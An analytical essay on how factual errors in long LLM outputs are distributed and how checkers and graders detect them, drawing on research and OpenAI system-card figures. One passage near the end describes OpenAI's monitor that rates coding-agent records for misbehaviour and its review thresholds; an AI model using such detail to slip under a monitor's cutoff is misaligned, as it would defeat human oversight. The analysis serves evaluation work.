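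Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs*, had models write Wikipedia-style articles on 300 subjects. The articles averaged 644 tokens. Annotators labelled every sentence, first against chosen references and then against a wider range of sources. An article counts as hallucinated if any of its sentences does, so the labels allow a direct test of any-error verdicts on errors the models made unprompted.

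The detector compares the facts in an article with those in five newly generated articles and flags the original if any sentence scores below a threshold. This applies the worst-claim rule to sentences. With a fixed threshold, false alarms become more common as articles get longer, so a fair comparison across lengths would need a separate threshold for each length.

### Whether longer answers contain more errors

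The best way to combine claim scores depends on whether longer answers contain more false claims. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for texts of 100 to 500 words and checked them with BAFE. In biographies of 183 people, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

So both the number and the rate of errors grew. If the number of facts per word was about the same at every length, texts five times as long had eight to nine times as many errors.

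They tested three explanations. The first is that one error leads to others. They made the opening sentence of each biography less accurate and had GPT-4o continue from there. The precision of the opening dropped from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the precision of the later sentences stayed at about 91%. The second explanation is that a model makes more mistakes when it has already written a lot. They had GPT-4o write a section on someone's early life, then a 200-word section on the person's career. Lengthening the early-life section from 100 to about 400 words lowered the precision of the career section by only 0.24 points.

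The third explanation, that the model runs out of facts it can produce reliably, fit the results best. Texts of 400 words on one topic, such as a person's career, were 2.3 to 2.9 points less precise than texts that gave 200 words to each of two topics. In one case, GPT-4o's 100-word biography of an Indian judge correctly gave 2010 as the year he became chief justice of a state high court, while the 200-word version gave 2009.

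Part of the decline could come from BAFE, which counts a fact as an error if it finds no support for it. The obscure details that fill a longer biography are harder to find online even when they are true. BAFE's labels also differed from people's on about 11% of facts in its own test, which is more than the measured error rate. But if running out of familiar facts is the main cause, length alone need not raise the error rate, and a long report that keeps moving to new topics might have a nearly constant one.

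### Whether errors come in groups

ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, report much stronger patterns. They gave 16 small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, 600 prompts that each asked for five facts about a subject. Accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. It also depended on what came before. After four correct answers, the fifth was right 57% of the time, and after three mistakes in a row, accuracy was only 24%.

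They describe this as momentum, in which successes and errors reinforce themselves, but such runs can occur without it. Half of the subjects came from heavily viewed Wikipedia pages and half from rarely viewed ones. Suppose a model answers 50% of the questions about famous subjects correctly and 10% of those about obscure ones, with no answer affecting another. Its overall accuracy is 30%, but after four correct answers the subject is almost certainly famous, so the chance of a fifth is about 50%. Position can also contribute to the pattern, because three mistakes in a row can only come before the fourth or fifth fact, where accuracy is lower anyway.

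Zhao and colleagues' altered openings are better evidence about cause, and they suggest that one error rarely leads to others, at least in GPT-4o. Within a biography, the correlation between errors in neighbouring facts was only about 0.1, and for facts further apart it was close to zero. But this calculation measures each error against the average for its own biography, so it can't show that one biography has 20 errors and another has none.

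The two studies are therefore compatible, since errors seem to be scattered fairly evenly within an answer but concentrated in answers on obscure subjects. When errors are scattered, adding up the scores in each paragraph helps little. When they are concentrated in certain answers, a verdict on whether an answer contains any error is more informative, but calibration is harder. Fresh answers about an obscure subject probably differ more even on true claims, so unless the calibration claims cover similar subjects, an alarm may mean only that the subject is obscure.

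### Which test suits these error rates

GPT-4o wrote about one claim every four words in the biographies from Bouchard and colleagues' study, and one every five words in the study's other texts. Combining these figures with Zhao and colleagues' error rates gives a rough idea of which test suits each length of text.

| Text by GPT-4o | Claims | False claims expected | Best test in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
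| Biography, 100 words | 25 | 1.4 | Worst claim |
| Biography, 500 words | 125 | 12 | Average |
| Other subject, 100 words | 20 | 0.4 | Worst claim |
| Other subject, 500 words | 100 | 3 | Worst claim or higher criticism |

The average is competitive only for the long biographies, where nearly every text has an error. Even for the other subjects, about 96% of 500-word texts would contain at least one false claim if errors were independent. For texts like these, identifying the false claims is more useful than detecting whether there are any.

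Detection becomes more useful as models improve. If a model made errors at a tenth of GPT-4o's rate on the other subjects, about 27% of its 100-claim texts would contain at least one error, and most of those would contain exactly one. The worst-claim score would then be the right choice, but at a 5% false alarm rate, the 2025 checkers in the table would catch the error less than a tenth of the time.

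## Figures from deployed systems and long research reports

The error rates in the last section came from biographies and encyclopedia topics. OpenAI has also published error rates for the kinds of questions people ask ChatGPT.

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had models with web browsing answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Another language model, also with web access, then looked for factual errors in the answers. The card charts the share of all claims that contain a minor or major error, the share of responses with at least one major error, and the number of correct claims per response.

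| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

The last column uses the earlier formula for the chance of at least one error and assumes that every response has the average number of claims (about 7.5 for gpt-5-thinking, including incorrect ones). The figures date from August 2025 and are too high for current models, but they show how far the relationship between the two rates can be from what independence would predict.

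### Severity and clustering

If errors were independent, 29% of gpt-5-thinking's responses would contain at least one, but only 4.8% had a major error. The gap may exist because most of the errors are minor or because they are concentrated in a few responses.

If errors were independent and the whole gap came from severity, about 0.65% of claims would contain a major error, so about one error in seven would be major. If instead every error were major and the whole gap came from clustering, the 4.8% of responses with errors would have to contain about seven errors each. That is nearly every claim in an average response, so some of the errors must be minor unless the responses with errors were much longer than the rest. For o3, the same calculations give one major error in every four or five errors under the first assumption, and about five errors per bad response under the second.

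Uneven response lengths matter less. If half of the responses had one claim and half had 14, independent errors would still affect about 26% of the responses.

So we can't tell from the two published rates how much errors cluster, which matters for choosing a test. Knowing either the share of claims with a major error or the share of responses with any error would resolve most of the uncertainty.

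### One model with two sets of figures

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, uses the same pair of measures. According to Aigazine, its charts give these values.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Four months earlier, OpenAI had reported rates of 4.5% and 4.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. Between the two cards, the model's claim-level rate fell by three quarters while its response-level rate rose by half. If the mix of minor and major errors and the way errors cluster stayed the same, its answers would need about six times as many claims to produce both changes. It seems more likely that the prompts or the grader changed. Comparing models within one card is therefore much safer than comparing them across cards.

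OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports that 93.9% of GPT-5.2's answers with web search had no errors, up from 91.2% for GPT-5.1, so answers with errors were about 30% less common. Without search, the share without errors rose only from 87.3% to 88.0%. The 91.2% for GPT-5.1 matches the 8.8% in the table, so "without errors" probably means without a major error, although the two sources differ by 0.3 points for GPT-5.2.

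OpenAI adds that claim-level error rates are far lower than response-level ones because most responses contain many claims. For GPT-5.2, 5.8% of responses had a major error and 0.8% of claims were incorrect. Each response with a major error has at least one incorrect claim, so the responses must have averaged at least about seven claims. If the average were 7.5, as it was for gpt-5-thinking in August, and errors were independent, 5.9% of responses would contain an incorrect claim. Nearly all of those responses would need to have a major error, and errors could hardly cluster, so the responses in this test were probably longer.

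### Harder prompts and different metrics

OpenAI changed its hallucination tests several times in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no hallucination test among its baseline safety evaluations. The cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra report tests on conversations in which people had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. An August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), adds one set of prompts that call for many facts and another of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

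| Release | Prompts | Claim-level measure | Response-level measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 | Representative of ChatGPT use | Any error | At least one major error |
| GPT-5.5 | Flagged by users | Relative change in correctness | Relative change in responses with an error |
| GPT-5.6, July | Flagged by users | None | Any error, and repeats of the flagged error |
| GPT-5.6, August | Fact-heavy, flagged and high-stakes | Any error | At least one error |
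| GPT-6 Astra | Flagged by users | None | Any error, and repeats of the flagged error |

OpenAI warns that rates on these prompts don't reflect ordinary use. The August response-level rate is also stricter than the one for GPT-5.2, even on identical answers, because its definition drops the word "major".

OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because they contained more claims. If the 23% figure means that the error rate per claim fell by 23%, and errors are independent, GPT-5.5 would have had to make roughly 20% to 26% more claims per response. Taken literally, the figure would mean that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, which is possible on prompts chosen because they had led to errors.

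The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5* that such prompts should also give any new model a small advantage. Suppose two models each get 10% of prompts wrong, their mistakes are unrelated, and each model fails on the same prompts every time. If the test uses only prompts that the older model got wrong, the older model fails on all of them and the newer one on 10%. The newer model then looks ten times better, although the two are equally good, because the test leaves out the prompts on which only the newer model fails.

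Shorter answers also tend to lower a response-level error rate, because they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol makes slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5. But on HealthBench, a test of health answers in the same card, Sol's answers averaged 1,764 characters and GPT-5.5's 2,313. If half of GPT-5.5's responses contained an error, making 24% fewer claims at the same error rate per claim would reduce that share to 41%. Sol could therefore have a slightly lower response-level rate but a higher rate per claim, assuming its answers were shorter by a similar proportion in the flagged conversations. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, and OpenAI adjusts those scores for length.

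OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors than Sol's system card. Length is less likely to explain the difference here, because Astra's HealthBench answers were almost exactly as long as Sol's.

The figures in Astra's launch announcement were less stable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's hallucination rate was listed as 4.2% at first, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again the next day. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was 66% or 79% lower than Sol's, depending on the version.

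OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, test setup and run. That could be as large as a rate of 4.2%. Chance alone would make two independent runs differ by a few points about a third of the time with 100 test items, but less than 1% of the time with 1,000. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card didn't include the number of items.

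Anthropic's closest equivalent uses short questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 70.2% correct answers on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. SimpleQA Verified is Google's version of an OpenAI benchmark, and AA-Omniscience covers 42 fields. When an answer contains only one claim, the claim-level and response-level rates are the same, so these results can't show how errors are spread across a longer text.

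Benchmarks such as SimpleQA are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly without web access, while 4.5% of its claims were incorrect on ordinary prompts with browsing.

### From chat answers to research reports

Deep research agents can write reports with hundreds of claims. In GPT-5.2's chat answers, 0.8% of claims were wrong. At that rate, a 300-claim report would contain 2.4 errors on average, and 91% of such reports would contain at least one if errors were independent.

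In 2025, OpenAI checked long answers with a compromise between claim-by-claim and holistic checking. One instance of o3 listed the factual claims relevant to the prompt. Other instances then received these claims in batches of ten, along with the prompt and the full response. They searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure.

With this method, a checker can see that "the maximum dose" refers to patients with kidney disease, even if the extracted claim doesn't mention them. But a 300-claim report needs 30 batches, so the checker reads the whole report 30 times. Doubling the report's length doubles both the number of batches and the text in each, so total reading quadruples. o3 may also repeat a mistake across a batch, for instance if it relies on one misleading page for all ten claims.

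DeepFact, a 2026 benchmark for research reports, also has a checker that uses the whole document. The benchmark's labels can be revised, which matters when errors are rare. Suppose three of a report's 300 claims are false, and an annotator finds all three but also marks 2% of the true claims as false. The report then has nine "false" labels, six of them wrong. A perfect checker would flag only the three real errors, so it would appear to have caught only a third of the false claims.

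Revision can correct such labels if someone rechecks each one when a checker presents evidence against it. Revision is less likely to catch a false claim that the annotator and the checkers all accept, because nobody disputes it.

### Checking only the key statements

DeepResearchEval, another benchmark for research reports, checks only key statements. This saves work and also relaxes the cutoff for an alarm.

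If a checker with a separation of μ = 3 examines all 300 claims, it has a 28% chance of flagging a lone false claim at the Bonferroni cutoff. If it examines only 60 and the false claim is among them, the chance is 44%. But a random selection of 60 includes the false claim only a fifth of the time, so the overall chance of catching it is 9%. Checking 60 claims instead of 300 improves the overall chance only if the selection has at least a 63% chance of including the false claim.

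In a report on medicine, a program that reliably picks out doses and drug interactions might achieve this for the errors that matter most. A program that picks the report's main conclusions might skip the dose table. Errors may also be more common in obscure details than in central statements, as the study of GPT-4o's longer biographies suggested. In that case, the error rate among key statements would understate the rate for the whole report.

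### A second look at flagged claims

In two-stage checking, a first pass that uses little compute examines every claim and flags the suspicious ones. A stronger agent then re-examines only those.

Suppose three of 300 claims are false. The low-compute pass catches 95% of false claims and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. The stronger agent catches 90% and wrongly flags 2%. The table gives averages per report.

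| Procedure | Claims the stronger agent checks | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap pass alone | 0 | 2.9 | 59 | 5% |
| Stronger agent alone | 300 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 31% |
| Both stages, unrelated mistakes | 62 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 68% |
| Both stages, fully shared mistakes | 62 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 31% |

Before any check, the odds that a claim is false are 1 to 99. A flag from the first pass multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. If the two stages make unrelated mistakes, a flag from the stronger agent multiplies them by 0.90/0.02, or 45. The odds that a claim flagged by both is false are then about 2.2 to 1, a probability of about 68%.

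In the last row, the cheap pass flags every true claim that the stronger agent would wrongly flag, and the stronger agent misses every false claim that the cheap pass misses. The stronger agent's false alarm rate is then 10% instead of 2% among the true claims it checks, because the cheap pass has already removed the easy ones. The second flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by only about 9.5, and the final list is the same as if the stronger agent had checked every claim alone. The cheap pass still saves nearly 80% of the expensive checks.

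At these flag rates, if the stronger agent costs 20 times as much per claim as the cheap pass, the two-stage procedure costs about a quarter as much as using the stronger agent on every claim. The procedure saves money whenever the stronger agent costs at least 1.3 times as much per claim as the cheap pass.

The second stage can't catch a false claim that the first stage didn't flag, so the first stage should flag claims readily. OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its coding agents illustrates this, although it doesn't check factual claims. A model rates each record from 0 to 4 for severity, and people mainly review those rated 3 or 4. OpenAI tested the model on 63 records that people had labelled as borderline cases of level 3. It rated 69% of them at 3 or above, and 98.2% at 2 or above. If people also reviewed records rated 2, they would see nearly all the borderline cases but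 would have more records to read.

Running the same checker again is a weaker second check. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of true claims and would flag three quarters of those every time, perhaps because the top search result is wrong. If a claim must be flagged in three separate runs, the random mistakes almost disappear, but about 4.5 of the original 5.9 wrong flags remain. The checker may miss false claims just as consistently. A different search engine or a reference book would help more than another run, as long as it didn't repeat the same wrong information.

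### Errors that the grader misses

The graders that produced the published rates are language models too, as OpenAI acknowledges. For GPT-5, OpenAI had people independently assess claims that its grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had.

This is some evidence in the grader's favour, but it doesn't give a detection rate. The 75% probably doesn't come from a sample of ordinary claims. The grader marked at most about 13% of any model's claims as incorrect. For people to disagree with it on 25% of such claims, they would have had to reject almost all of its flags and mark at least another 12% of the claims as incorrect. A more plausible explanation is that the sample included extra suspected errors. And because people assessed only extracted claims,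 the comparison couldn't reveal false claims that the grader had failed to extract.

The published rate counts every claim that the grader flags, rightly or wrongly, so a low rate means the grader raises few false alarms. At a rate of 0.8%, the grader can't be wrongly flagging much more than 0.8% of true claims. But a low rate doesn't limit how many errors the grader could be missing. If the grader raised no false alarms but missed half of the errors, a published rate of 0.8% would mean a true rate of 1.6%, and a 300-claim report would contain 4.8 errors on average instead of 2.4.

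Such misses are more likely when the model and the grader use the same sources. If a model with web browsing repeats a mistake from a web page, a grader that searches the web may find the same page and approve the claim.

People could estimate how many errors the grader missed by carefully checking a random sample of the claims it approved. If the published error rate is 0.8% and the grader raised no false alarms, 1,000 approved claims would contain about eight errors if it missed half of all errors, and about one if it missed a tenth.
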